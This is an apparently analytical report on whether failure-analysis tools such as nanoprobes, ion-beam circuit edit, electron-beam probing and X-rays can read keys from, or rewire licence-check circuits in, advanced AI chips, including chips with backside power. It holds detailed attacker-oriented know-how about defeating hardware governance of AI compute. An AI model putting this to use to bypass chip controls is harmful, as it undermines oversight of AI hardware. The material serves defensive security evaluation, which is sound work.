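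These results show that needles can reach single transistors in the newest generation. The circuits tested were much simpler than an AI processor, and an inverter ring is a common test structure with a regular layout. Still, an AI chip's transistors are no harder to touch once an analyst has found the right ones.

An operator can also probe a chip without its manufacturer's cooperation. In Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Localize and characterize single transistor SRAM defects with the nProber IV*, a demonstration of one of the company's instruments, the operator probes single transistors in a 7 nm chip that anyone could buy.

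Nanoprobing has its own practical limits. The most advanced commercial instrument that Krachenfels and colleagues knew of in 2020 had eight needles, enough for two or three transistors at a time. The needles can also damage the contacts. *All-In-One Nanoprobing Technique on Advance Technology Node FEOL* (Goh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure developed at Qualcomm partly to reduce this damage. Dahanayaka (2026) points out in *A Review of Defect Localization Techniques in FinFET Devices* that needles cannot show where the fault lies inside a transistor with several fins.

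That last limit matters to a failure analyst but hardly to an attacker, who can't recover a key that existed only in a register anyway. The register loses its contents when the power goes off, and the chip no longer runs once analysts have removed its wiring. A key burned into fuses is more exposed, because a blown fuse remains physically different from an intact one. To protect a secret against nanoprobing, the designer should make sure that it exists only while the chip has power.

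### An experiment that would settle the question

The best test would be to fill ordinary registers in a 5 nm or 3 nm processor with random bits, try to read them with a laser and report the error rate. An attacker could recover a key despite a few errors. If 1% of the bits in a 256-bit key are wrong, there will typically be two or three errors, and a computer could quickly try all of the roughly 2.8 million ways to change up to three bits. If 10% are wrong, there will be about 26 errors, and far too many possible corrections to search. A few percentage points in the error rate could therefore determine whether an attack succeeds.

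The experimenters should use the closely packed registers of a real processor, with neighbouring registers also holding unknown bits, and try to read them with and without the layout. If they could not read the bits even with the full layout and the best available probe, there would be much more reason to count small circuits as protection against reading. If they could read the bits only with the layout, the protection would last only until the design leaked.

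For gate-all-around transistors, someone would have to measure how strong the laser signal is when the channels are hidden. *Investigation of LVI application for Nanosheet Devices*, by IBM engineers (Song, Cestero and colleagues, October 2026), examines laser imaging of these devices. Laser imaging usually maps transistors that are switching, so even a strong signal would not show whether an attacker could read a stored bit. Testing that would require a separate measurement with a varying supply voltage.

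A chip designer such as Nvidia could run these tests on its own products, since it already has the chips, layouts and laser probes. If it wanted to claim that small circuits protect a governed AI chip from being read, it could publish the error rates.

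## Whether ion beams can still cut and rewire the newest circuits

An attacker who wants to bypass a licence check has to change the circuit and leave the rest of the chip working. Engineers have used focused ion beams to make such changes to 7 nm chips, but nobody appears to have published an edit of a 5 nm or newer chip. The beams are already narrower than the wires in these chips. It is harder to dig a narrow hole deep enough, to aim it accurately, and to avoid damaging the transistors beside it.

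### Why engineers edit finished chips

Wiring mistakes and logic errors still reach finished chips despite extensive automated checking, according to the conference tutorial *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam) as a Microchip Circuit* (2025). Engineers can test a correction faster by editing a few existing chips than by ordering new masks. Kang, Herschbein and colleagues, who worked in a chip factory's analysis laboratory, reported in *Intro to Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Chip Circuit Edit* (2016) that an edited chip takes one or two weeks, while new wafers take up to three months. Engineers can also use an edited chip to check whether the mistake was the only one, and software developers can work with it while they wait for the corrected version.

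EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) says that an edit costs hundreds or thousands of dollars and takes hours, while new wafers would cost $5 million to $10 million and take six to eight weeks. EAG sells edits, so it has reason to choose a comparison that favors them. But even at ten times the quoted price, an edit would cost far less than new wafers.

The beam removes material by knocking atoms out of whatever it hits. The operator can also release a gas over the surface. Some gases react with the material under the beam, which speeds up the cutting and can make it more selective. Others break down under the beam and leave behind metal or an insulator. An operator can use one machine to cut a wire, dig down to two others, join them with new metal and cover the result. The beam also produces an image of the surface, because the ions knock out electrons that a detector collects.

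The operator finds the right spot by lining the chip up with its layout. An infrared camera gives a rough position through the silicon. The operator then opens a small window and matches the structures in the ion image to the layout. This works only if there are recognisable features nearby, and every ion image wears away a little of the surface.

Because flip-chip packaging hides the wiring, operators usually work from the back of the chip. They must first thin the silicon, which is hard to do evenly because large chips do not lie flat. One chip that Kang and colleagues worked on bowed by more than 100 micrometres after they removed its lid, so they had to map its thickness and correct for the curve to thin it evenly to about 10 micrometres.

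### What limits the precision of a cut

Petrie's first countermeasure against circuit edit is that AI chips have features smaller than the resolution of common gallium beams. If resolution means the beam's width, this claim is wrong for wires. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) puts the precision of ion-beam tools at about 2.5 nm. The finest wires are about 14 nm wide in TSMC's N5 process and 12 nm in N3. Only the transistors' fins, at roughly 6 nm, come close to the beam's width.

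However, the cut is much wider than the beam. At 30 kiloelectronvolts (keV), a typical working energy, a gallium ion travels about 30 nm into silicon and scatters sideways on the way. Stray ions at the edge of the beam widen the cut further.

Intel engineers measured a neon beam's cut on a thin slice from a 14 nm wafer. Tan, Hallstein and colleagues report in *GFIS in Semiconductor Applications* that the cut, made between two neighbouring contacts, was only 14 nm wide at its narrowest point. Gallium cuts were about twice as wide.

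A 28 nm cut centred on one of the finest wires in N5 would stop 7 nm short of the wires on either side. In N3 the gap would be about 3 nm. The operator would have to aim at least that accurately to avoid hitting a neighbouring wire. A 14 nm cut would allow an error of 14 nm in N5 and 10 nm in N3, which is still tight but easier to achieve. However, the Intel team was cutting a slice it had already taken out of the wafer, and nothing in the slice had to work afterwards.

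A hole can be only a certain number of times deeper than it is wide, because the loosened atoms have to escape and any gas has to get in. The neon cut reached a depth-to-width ratio of 27 to 1, through a slice 380 nm thick. In 2020, EAG gave the smallest possible hole as 100 nm wide and 2 micrometres deep, a ratio of 20 to 1. The table compares these sizes with the spacing of the finest wires in three processes.

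| Dimension | Size | In N5 wire spacings (28 nm) | In N3 wire spacings (23 nm) | In 18A wire spacings (32 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of typical ion-beam tools | about 2.5 nm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neon cut in a thin slice | 14 nm | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gallium cut in a thin slice | about 28 nm | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Depth a 30 keV gallium ion travels in silicon | about 30 nm | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
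| EAG's smallest hole | 100 nm | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

A hole that spans three or four wires cannot reach one of them without touching the others. EAG says that even in most 20 nm and 28 nm designs, no hole is small enough to reach the target directly. Operators therefore open a large area first, then make smaller holes in its floor. The finest wires lie within a few hundred nanometres of the transistors, so when operators work from the back of the chip, the last hole can be shallow and therefore narrow.

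Petrie's claim therefore describes holes better than beams. Holes are also shrinking more slowly than they once did. Intel's had already reached 120 nm in 2010, and EAG's figure ten years later is only slightly smaller. Part of this apparent slowdown may come from comparing Intel's own laboratory with EAG's commercial service.

### Damaged transistors and poor wires

An edit can succeed mechanically and still slow the circuit. Intel's Tan and colleagues tested this on a ring of seven inverters in a 22 nm chip. A 10 keV neon beam placed 15 nm from the transistors slowed the ring by 0.5%. A 15 keV neon beam and a 40 keV gallium beam each slowed it by 1.5%.

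A 1.5% change may matter to a design team checking whether a circuit meets its target speed, while an attacker could run the chip a little slower. But the test covered one simple circuit made with a much older process. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* says that chips with fin transistors have thinner insulating layers and that the beam can more easily alter how those transistors perform.

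The new wires also conduct poorly because the gases that supply the metal leave carbon in it. Deposited tungsten or platinum often has 10 to 100 times the resistance of the pure metal, according to *Laser-Based Copper Deposition for Semiconductor Debug Applications* (DiBattista, Silverman and Mulholland, 2023).

A new wire 10 micrometres long and 100 nm wide and thick would have a resistance of about 17 ohms if made of pure copper, but between 560 and 5,600 ohms if made of deposited tungsten. If the wire drives a load of 10 femtofarads, a plausible value for a short connection, a resistance of 5,600 ohms adds a delay of about 56 picoseconds, or a tenth of a clock cycle at 1.8 GHz. That could be enough to make a fast signal arrive late.

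The operator can avoid most of this delay where there is room for a bigger wire. A wire ten times as wide and ten times as thick has a hundredth of the resistance. But the new metal meets the old inside a narrow hole, where a bigger wire won't fit, so the resistance is higher there. DiBattista and colleagues, of the equipment maker Varioscale and Intel, propose using a laser to deposit nearly pure copper instead. A laser spot is too large for the finest connections, but it could form probe pads and the longer parts of a new wire.

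Edits may not last, either. Someone debugging a chip may need it for a few weeks, while the holder of an unlicensed AI chip would want it to run hot for years. *Developing Higher Quality Conductors and Insulators to Enable Fieldable FIB Edits* warns that implanted gallium can contaminate the new metal and the insulation beside it, which makes the edit less reliable. The project's goal was to find better materials so that edited chips could be used in the field.

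### Lower energies and other ions

The simplest way to protect the transistors is to slow the ions down. At 5 keV, a gallium ion travels only about 10 nm into silicon. Thermo Fisher says an operator can then open a larger window without risking the device. Seeing more of the circuit makes it easier to line up the layout with it.

A lower-energy ion beam is harder to focus. The ions in a beam have slightly different energies, and a lens bends the slower ones more. The resulting blur is proportional to ΔE/E, where E is the beam energy and ΔE is the energy spread. If the spread stays the same, lowering the beam energy from 30 to 5 keV makes this part of the blur six times larger.

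*Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* (2022) describes a compromise in which engineers uncovered the circuit at 5 keV, covered it with a protective layer and made the edit at 30 keV, where the image is sharper. Electrical tests showed "only a minor parametric shift", meaning the transistors' measured properties had barely changed. The work included an edit of a 7 nm chip.

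Another approach is to change the source of the ions. Its most important property is brightness, which Höflich, Hobler and colleagues (2023), in *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies*, define as

B = I / (A × Ω)

where I is the current, A is the area that emits the ions and Ω is the solid angle into which they fly. A brighter source can put the same current into a smaller spot. Helium and neon sources are the brightest that anyone has built, because the ions come from just three atoms at the tip of a needle. Intel engineers measured a resolution of 0.54 nm for helium and 2.45 nm for neon, according to AVS's *Advanced Ion Microscopy Poster Session* (2018). The same engineers said that gallium was struggling to meet all the needs of circuit edit.

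The fine tip typically lasts a few days to a few weeks before the user must form a new one, according to Höflich and colleagues. Notte, Rahman and colleagues write in *Neon Gas Field Ion Source* that short lifetimes and unsteady beams had hampered this type of source since its invention in 1955. Gallium sources are steadier, which helps explain why most laboratories still use them.

The best resolution also comes at a very low current, which makes cutting slow. At the 100 femtoamperes that Intel used, about 620,000 ions reach the chip each second. If each neon ion removed one silicon atom, a hole 100 nm wide and 2 micrometres deep would take almost half an hour. Neon removes roughly 30 times as much material per ion as helium, according to *Helium Ion Microscopy. Extending the frontiers of nanotechnology*, from the manufacturer Zeiss, so helium would need about 13 hours for the same hole.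 Helium also tends to lodge in the silicon instead of removing it, so it is better for imaging than for cutting. A laboratory can save time by doing the rough digging with gallium and finishing with neon, and machines with both beams were on sale by 2016.

Cesium may offer a better balance. The American company zeroK NanoTech cools cesium atoms with lasers before ionising them. The resulting ions have nearly the same energy, which makes the beam easier to focus at low energy. Adam Steele, a co-founder, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *zeroK NanoTech* that gallium works well for most purposes but that shrinking circuits require more precision. Steele has a product to sell, but Intel was interested enough to make trial edits with zeroK's beam on its own 10 nm process, which it presented in the same 2018 session.

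### Targets larger than the finest wires

An engineer can often choose where to make a change. Kang and colleagues describe a customer's request to remove two unwanted inverters from a circuit by cutting wires in the second and third metal layers. They pointed out that an operator working from the back of the chip could instead remove the inverters' transistors and connect the input to the output using the lowest layer of wiring.

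An inverter in a 5 nm-class process measures roughly 100 by 200 nm, which is at least as large as the smallest hole EAG could make in 2020, but the neighboring cells leave hardly any margin. Removing a cell is easier than replacing its function, because replacing it still requires contact with fine wires.

The thicker wires in the upper layers are easier to edit, but only from the front. Design teams can do this on a bare die before it is packaged. Someone holding a finished AI chip has to work from the back, where the transistors and finest wires lie in front of the thick ones. Small features therefore hinder an attacker more than they hinder the chip's designers.

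Petrie's licence-checking blocks are large compared with any ion beam. At the H100's average density, a block of 40,000 transistors would cover a square about 20 micrometres on a side. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each block also does a small job that the chip needs, such as routing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so removing or crudely damaging a block would probably leave that part of the chip switched off. The attacker would need to make a precise change inside the block, where wire size matters, and then repeat it in thousands of other blocks.

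This may be the best argument for Petrie's first countermeasure. Small features offer little protection if an attacker can succeed by destroying something large, but more if the design forces the attacker to alter something small and keep its neighbours working.

### Published edits at 7 nm and below

EAG says it has edited 7 nm chips for customers that were still developing their products. It does not say what the edits were or how many attempts failed. It also says operators can edit any node, "even cutting-edge ones", if they can find a place with enough clearance. This condition matters because an attacker cannot move a security circuit to a less crowded part of the chip.

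Somewhat better evidence comes from Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs the Trainium AI chips. Its engineers worked with Thermo Fisher on a way to expose 7 nm circuits from the back with a low-energy gallium beam. In *Influence of Dose Delivery of Low-Beam Energy STI Exposure on FinFET Devices*, Wong, Sidorov and colleagues (2020) report "virtually no impact" on how the device functioned. However, most of the team worked for Thermo Fisher, which sells the machines, and exposing a circuit is only the first part of an edit. Annapurna has still continued to invest in the technique, and Haimson's *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow* presents the company's work on editing advanced nodes at low energy.

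These results do not directly contradict Petrie, who claims protection only for processes below 7 nm. The finest wires are 40 nm apart in TSMC's 7 nm process and 28 nm apart in its 5 nm process (N5), almost a third closer. An operator who could barely edit a 7 nm chip might fail on a 5 nm one.

Intel's 10 nm process, on which it tried the cesium beam in 2018, has a finest wire spacing of 36 nm, and the spacing in 18A is only about a tenth smaller, at 32 nm. If wire spacing were the only obstacle, a beam that could edit Intel's 10 nm chips should come close to editing 18A. The greater difficulty with 18A is the power wiring on the back of the chip.

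The evidence for gate-all-around chips consists only of vendors' claims. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Centrios HX webinar* presents the Centrios system as suitable for editing such chips, including those with power rails buried beneath the transistors. In its announcement of the machine, the company promises better resolution at lower currents and energies but gives no measurements.

Nobody appears to have published success rates for circuit edit by process node. Akerson (2023) says in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* that not even experts have "a 100% success rate", and he has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty because he works for Thermo Fisher, which sells editing machines. Novel, Demenev and Ferrario (2024) report in *Research by Fondazione Bruno Kessler on Strategies to Improve the Yield* that they recovered about 90% of the defective channels on a custom chip. Their employer, an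 Italian research institute, has no editing machine to sell. However, they used a plasma beam, which removes material quickly but is less precise than a gallium beam, so their result is a poor guide to work on 5 nm wires.

A design team can tolerate a low success rate because it usually has spare chips and may need only a few that work. An attacker might also sacrifice some chips to get one working copy. The missing figures therefore matter more for estimating the cost of each edited chip than for deciding whether an edit is possible.

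Engineers now publish very little about editing dies. In ASM International's *50th International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2024), the only contribution with "circuit edit" in its title is a tutorial. ASM International lists one paper on circuit editing in the following year's proceedings, about the wiring of a package. The 2026 conference had a session called *FIB Sample Preparation & Circuit Edit*, but all four talks on its programme were about preparing samples.

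This could mean that circuit edit is in decline, or that companies keep their methods secret. Part of the effort has also shifted to opening holes for electron-beam probes in chips with power wiring on the back, as in *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026). Making these holes requires many of the same skills as circuit edit.

Published attacks are no more informative. According to *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices*, attacks that open the chip and cause errors with lasers or ion beams have worked on simpler devices but have been of limited use against phone processors, as far as the public record shows. Phone processors were usually the first chips made on each new node, but they also have crowded packages and other defences, so their small features may not be why these attacks have had limited use.

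### What the industry's roadmap asked for

In 2016, Kang and colleagues said that chips were shrinking faster than circuit-editing tools were improving, and they asked researchers and toolmakers for help. One of those colleagues, Steven Herschbein, later co-wrote the part of the industry's roadmap that covers circuit edit, *EDFAS FA Technology Roadmap Die-Level Roadmap Council (DLRC) Post-Isolation Domain Technical Report* (Narang, Chuan and colleagues, 2023).

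According to the roadmap's published summary, circuit edit operators need sharper images of small structures, especially at the bottom of deep holes, and better infrared images through the silicon. They also need finer control of the gases and better deposited metals and insulators. The summary suggests a next-generation tool that combines an ion beam with an electron beam, which would let operators look at the circuit without wearing it away. It gives no success rates and names no node at which editing would stop working.

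The roadmap's 2023 edition predicts that the greatest challenge for circuit edit will come from power rails on the back of the die, which would block the side from which most operators now work. No newer edition seems to cover circuit edit in as much detail.

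## Whether power wiring on the back of the chip shuts the tools out

Intel's 18A process is much harder to probe with light than TSMC's N5, which is five years older, even though 18A's finest wires are further apart. 18A is harder to probe because its power wiring covers the back of the transistors. A foundry can make this structural change, called backside power delivery, without shrinking anything, as Intel did for its Blue Sky Creek test chip. Backside power delivery is the hardest test so far of the claim that failure analysis tools keep pace with new processes.

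Engineers can still locate faults in chips with power wiring on the back, and they can read signals where they manage to expose the circuit. Nobody appears to have published a successful circuit edit on such a chip.

The AI processors that Nvidia and AMD sell today don't have backside power. That is likely to change with TSMC's A16, which the company describes as optimised for high-performance computing products with dense power delivery. *TSMC Completes Development of 1.6nm A16 Process; Mass Production Set for Q4* (Design & Reuse, 2026) reported in August that development was complete. In mid-November, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) still described A16 production as a target for 2026, while Intel was already shipping 18A.

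### Metal on both sides

Infrared light passes through silicon but hardly at all through metal. In copper, light from a 1064 nm laser loses almost two thirds of its intensity every 12 nm, so a layer 100 nm thick transmits about one part in 4,000 of the light that enters it. A laser probe's light must cross the layer twice, which leaves about one part in 15 million. Some light could pass between the wires, but Blue Sky Creek had four metal layers on the back, and wires in neighbouring layers usually run at right angles, so few gaps line up.

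The chip also sits the other way round, with its back facing the package, because power enters through the back. *Inspection Apparatus and Method* (2024), a patent application that uses TSMC's name for backside power, "super power rail", describes the back as blocked by the power lines and the packaging. The front faces the cooler, beneath a supporting wafer that the factory bonded to it. An analyst who opens the package and removes this wafer reaches the thickest signal wires first and the transistors last. Analysts also worked from the front before flip-chip packaging, but they had far fewer layers of wiring to get through.

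### What the roadmap warned about in 2023

In May 2023, Nicholas Antoniou and Brendan Foran summarised the industry's roadmap in Electronic Device Failure Analysis. They wrote that PowerVia, Intel's backside power wiring, would further reduce access through the back of the chip, which critical tools for fault isolation and circuit edit relied on. They knew of no alternative to these techniques, though engineers were considering access from the front as "a partial solution". They listed "No known solution" for acquiring signals from the back of a PowerVia chip. Their warning was therefore mainly about losing access through the back, and it left open how much engineers could do from the front.

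Some companies were already working on this. The patent application, filed three months earlier, describes testing such chips from the front with an electron beam. Intel had built its own electron-beam prober by 2020. In November 2023 the roadmap's committee on fault isolation, which included engineers from Intel and Nvidia, wrote in Electronic Device Failure Analysis that electron-beam probing was "making a comeback". The committee also listed the method's drawbacks: samples needed extensive preparation, the chip had to run in a vacuum, where it was hard to cool, and engineers could not connect the prober directly to standard test equipment.

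The last drawback was soon resolved. The patent application had proposed a way to connect the two, and Kirby and Gu's *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, a 2024 white paper from the toolmaker Thermo Fisher, shows a test head attached to the prober's vacuum chamber. Public roadmaps may be a better guide to what laboratories can buy than to what a foundry has developed for itself.

The table lists the main methods that engineers have since tried on chips with backside power. None of them rewires a circuit.

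| Method | Ability it restores | Resolution | Effect on the chip | Public evidence on these chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron beam | Reading, and locating within a small area | Below 20 nm | Needs a hole down to the circuit | Conference abstracts and listings |
| Heat imaging | Locating | A few micrometres (estimate) | Little damage | Conference abstracts |
| Detectors reaching 2500 nm | Locating | About 500 nm (estimate) | Little damage | Report of a meeting |
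| X-rays | Locating | Below 1 micrometre | Slows transistors, and the effect builds up | Conference abstract |

### Reading with an electron beam

Under an electron beam, a wire at a positive voltage looks darker than one at zero because it pulls back some of the low-energy electrons that the beam knocks out. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor failure analysis using electron beam probing* gives a resolution below 20 nm for the company's prober, compared with 150 nm for laser probes.

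The best full paper on what this means for security is Amini, Jatzkowski and colleagues' *Comparative Study of E-beam and Optical Probing Approaches in Attacking the ICs* (2024). They used a 180 nm programmable chip without backside power and compared how well each method could follow a signal through a chain of ten inverters. When the signal switched only 100,000 times a second, it was barely distinguishable from noise with the optical methods. The electron beam worked down to 100 times a second and also showed transistors that weren't switching at all. An observer might therefore be able to read a stored key, whose bits don't change, without having to vary the supply voltage, as laser attacks have required.

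The beam also largely avoids the blurring that protects small circuits from lasers. Amini and colleagues say that at the beam energy they used, the electrons interact with a region about 35 nm across, and transistors outside it don't affect the image. The gates in 18A are 50 nm apart, so in principle an electron beam can distinguish neighbouring gates where a laser spot would cover several.

Noise is not much of an obstacle either. Engineers at Thermo Fisher estimated in Electronic Device Failure Analysis that when a typical beam rests on a point for one microsecond, the noise is equivalent to 140 millivolts on metal and 320 on silicon. If the circuit runs at 0.7 volts, an observer who counts anything above half of that as a 1 would misread about 0.6% of bits on metal and 14% on silicon. Resting the beam for 100 microseconds would cut the noise to a tenth and make errors extremely rare.

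Fast signals take longer to read. The prober fires one short pulse per run of the test and combines several hundred pulses for each point on the waveform, so a complete waveform can take several minutes. According to *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*, the prober could follow signals of up to 2 GHz in 2023, and Thermo Fisher was developing a 6 GHz version. Rudolf Schlangen of Nvidia, James Vickers of Thermo Fisher and other colleagues wrote a paper on capturing waveforms at video rate, which is in the programme of ASM International's *52nd International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2026).

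Intel has worked on electron-beam probing the longest. Joshi and colleagues describe using its 2020 prober to read voltages, map signals as engineers do with lasers, and disturb transistors with the beam. In 2021 Jennifer Huening and colleagues presented the method at a hardware security conference, describing it in their paper's title as a "High-Resolution Technique to Read Volatile Logic and Memory Arrays". In *E-Beaming Probing and E-beam-Assisted Devices Alteration* (2024), Huening, Tong and colleagues applied both reading and disturbing to chips with backside power. An engineer can also use the beam to locate a fault by disturbing one transistor at a time and watching whether a failing test starts to pass.

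The full fault isolation sequence that Intel presented in November 2025 combined probes like these with new ways of preparing samples and with electrical diagnosis tailored to the new chips. The abstract by Senger and colleagues is good evidence that Intel had a working method, since Intel was producing 18A chips at the time, but it gives no resolution or success rate.

At the same conference, Ke, Tsai and Lin (2025) presented a poster, *Failure Analysis of a 2nm device with BSPDN Architecture*, on electron-beam probing of A16. Ke and Lin work for TSMC, and Tsai works for Thermo Fisher. The programme lists no results, so it shows only that TSMC was using the method on A16 about a year before planned mass production.

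### Choosing where to dig

An electron beam can read only the parts of a chip it can reach, and sources disagree on whether it can reach the transistors through the wiring. Kirby and Gu show it doing so, but *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data*, by Schlangen and other Nvidia engineers, states that the beam needs a direct line of sight. Measurements by Amini and colleagues support the Nvidia paper, at least for reading voltages, because the low-energy electrons in their beam barely got below the surface. Faster electrons go deeper, but the slow electrons that carry the voltage signal still have to escape from the chip.

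Engineers therefore have to open a hole with an ion beam. Schlangen did this from the back in 2006, when the back was bare silicon. On a chip with backside power, he and his colleagues now plan to dig from the front. They point out that most chips for high-performance computing will have more than ten layers of metal on that side, and that most of the short wires between neighbouring cells will be in the lowest layer. A hole deep enough to reach those wires has to avoid every wire above them that the test needs.

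Nvidia's engineers use test data and simulation to choose the best places to dig these holes. Suppose diagnosis software has narrowed a fault to two cells whose wires are all buried. A simulation might show that a wire further along the signal path, in a higher layer, would carry a different signal depending on which cell was faulty. The engineers could then dig a shallower hole to that wire. This works only for someone who has the chip's layout and test patterns.

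A shallow hole is less useful for reading a whole key. A 256-bit key stored in 5 nm-class flip-flops would cover about 50 square micrometres. To expose all of it from the front, an attacker would have to remove a patch about 7 micrometres on a side from every layer above, including many wires that the chip may need. The attacker might instead look for a wire in a higher layer that carries the bits one after another.

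Kirby and Gu suggest that engineers can also reach the circuit from the back by carefully removing the layers there. But those layers supply the transistors with power, so an attacker who removed too much of the wiring beneath a register would erase the data they wanted to read. A fault analyst who made this mistake could restart the test if the circuit still worked, but an attacker might permanently lose a key that existed only in that register.

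Electron-beam probing may also make older AI chips such as the H100 less secure, because an analyst can reach their transistors from the back without cutting any wires. Amini and colleagues ground the silicon of their test chip down to 25 micrometres, cut a trench with an ion beam until about 3.5 micrometres remained, and polished away the rest. Doing the same to a much larger chip would be difficult, and the thin silicon would conduct heat poorly. But if laboratories buy electron-beam probers for A16, they can also use them on chips made on N5.

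### Heat and stray light

Amini and colleagues relied on optical methods to find the right area before they used the electron beam. Backside power wiring also blocks that first step, so engineers need another way to decide where to dig.

One option is to detect heat, which spreads easily through metal. In lock-in thermography, engineers repeatedly start and stop the activity that triggers a fault, keeping a steady rate, and film the chip with an infrared camera. A filter keeps only the temperature changes at that rate. The dynamic version does this while test equipment runs patterns on the chip, so it can reveal faults that appear only during operation.

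*Die-Level Defect Localization of Super Power Rail Using Dynamic Lock-In Thermography* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports several cases in which the team located defects on A16 by their heat. They used heat because the thick stack of metal meant that laser stimulation and photon emission were "no longer viable". In *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025), Lay Lay Goh and Jiajun Wu used a thermal camera to isolate a functional failure in programmable logic on a 2 nm-class chip with backside power. To examine the transistors from behind, they then removed the power wiring layer by layer, which destroyed the circuit.

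The drawback is that heat spreads sideways as well. The distance it travels during each cycle is roughly

μ = √(α / πf)

where f is the switching rate and α measures how fast heat spreads through the material. In silicon, μ is about 1.7 millimetres at 10 Hz and 0.17 millimetres at 1,000 Hz. The hottest point is much narrower than this, so engineers can still locate it fairly well. But the camera itself is limited by wavelength. At 4 micrometres, a typical wavelength for thermal cameras, an ordinary lens resolves about 3 micrometres, and a circle that wide holds about 700 transistors at the H100's average density. The 2023 roadmap listed external heat maps with a resolution below one micrometre as a gap.

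Heat imaging could help an attacker find a security circuit if the attacker can make the circuit switch on command. It would hardly help the attacker read a key, because the image averages the activity of hundreds of transistors over many cycles.

Engineers still see some use for light. The report on their November 2025 meeting, published in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, credits mercury cadmium telluride detectors, which reach about 2500 nm, with "superior imaging for backside power delivery architectures". Copper blocks light at 2500 nm about as well as at 1064 nm, so the detectors presumably record heat or light that escapes between the wires. This makes the report hard to compare with Wu and colleagues' statement that photon emission no longer works on A16. Results may depend on the layout of the power wires and the type of fault.

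Magnetic fields also pass through metal, and most materials in a chip and its package do not disturb them. At a 2023 meeting that Electronic Device Failure Analysis reported on, Fleming Bruckmaier of the sensor company Quantum Diamonds presented a diamond sensor that images the magnetic fields around electric currents. However, the image loses detail with distance, and the sensor has to stay outside a package that may be much thicker than the circuit.

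### X-rays and their cumulative dose

X-rays pass through metal much more easily than infrared light does. At 8 keV, they lose less than 5% of their intensity in a micrometre of copper. They also knock electrons loose in the insulation around a transistor. Some of the charge stays trapped there and changes the voltage at which the transistor switches. If engineers expose one spot at a time and repeat a failing test, they can find the spot where this small change affects the result.

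Engineers from Nvidia and the X-ray company Sigray tried the method in 2022 because they expected backside power to block their lasers, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The method was still crude at the 2023 meeting, where William Lo of Nvidia estimated that the beam was 10 to 20 micrometres wide. He could not reliably aim it at a particular device, so he scanned it over test devices 50 micrometres apart. The changes lasted for at least a working session. Someone in the audience suggested heating the chip to reverse them, but Lo did not know of anyone who had tried.

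By October 2026, Intel had a much narrower beam, about 1.6 micrometres wide. Oh, Wang and von Haartman (2026), in *X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors*, used it to find a fault in a complex chip with gate-all-around transistors and backside power. The fault was in a scan chain, a built-in test circuit that diagnosis software relies on. Siemens offers new software for the same problem in *Chain diagnosis improvements for the age of backside power*, arguing that physical fault isolation has become "extremely challenging".

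The Intel team scanned the beam across the suspect area in steps of 1 micrometre and then 0.25 micrometres. The beam was wider than either step, but the team could look for where the chip's response changed most sharply between positions. This narrowed the fault to specific scan cells and a spot less than a micrometre across. A second type of X-ray measurement confirmed the result, and it also matched the hot spots the team found with a heating laser. The laser evidently still had some effect on this chip, perhaps because the metal absorbed its light and conducted the heat to the transistors.

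The X-ray dose builds up with each exposure, and Intel's engineers measured a slowdown in test circuits that grew with the dose. A beam 1.6 micrometres wide exposes each point about twice if it moves in steps of 1 micrometre, and about 32 times if it moves in steps of 0.25 micrometres. If the beam rests equally long at each position, the finer scan therefore delivers 16 times the dose. Engineers have to find the fault before the X-rays change the circuit too much for the test to be informative.

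Intel also used X-rays to affect a working die beneath other dies in a realistic stack, although this required longer exposures. AI processors increasingly contain such stacks, so X-rays may become useful even where the power wiring is not the main obstacle.

So far, the method only locates circuits. The patent application *Testing a Semiconductor Device Using X-Rays* proposes reading a circuit's state from the way X-rays scatter, but Intel's published results do not include this. The lasting slowdown alters the chip in a sense, but a beam this wide affects some 200 transistors at once and cannot connect or disconnect a wire.

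### Editing from the other side

The 2023 roadmap listed "No known solution" for both fault isolation and circuit edit, and circuit edit still seems to lack one. An engineer using an electron beam only has to dig down to the wires and look at them, but a circuit edit also requires cutting or connecting them.

Backside power makes some edits easier for someone who has a packaged chip, because they now reach the thick upper signal wires first, just beneath the supporting wafer, instead of last. These wires are large enough for ion beams to cut and reconnect, and dense power wiring no longer takes up space among them on the front of the chip.

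A designer who wants backside power to protect a licence check should therefore keep the wires that control the check in the lowest layers on the front, between the rest of the signal wiring and the power wiring. A control signal that crosses the chip in an upper layer might be more exposed than it was before the power wiring moved to the back.

### Whether the tools arrived in time

Intel had a usable method before volume production. It had built its electron-beam prober by 2020, found the planted errors in Blue Sky Creek by 2023 and began producing Panther Lake in late 2025. But it kept adding tools after that. In October 2026, its engineers described their X-ray result as the first of its kind on such a complex chip.

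TSMC also seems to have prepared early, since the work on A16 with electron beams and heat appeared in November 2025, about a year before the planned start of mass production. Both companies had good reason to prepare, because they needed these methods to improve their yields.

Chip designers are less far along than the foundries. Nvidia's engineers wrote in October 2026 that electron-beam probing "is being redeveloped", and they were still working out where to dig into the chip. Nvidia has no A16 product on sale yet, so it may be ready in time, but it will have had less practice.

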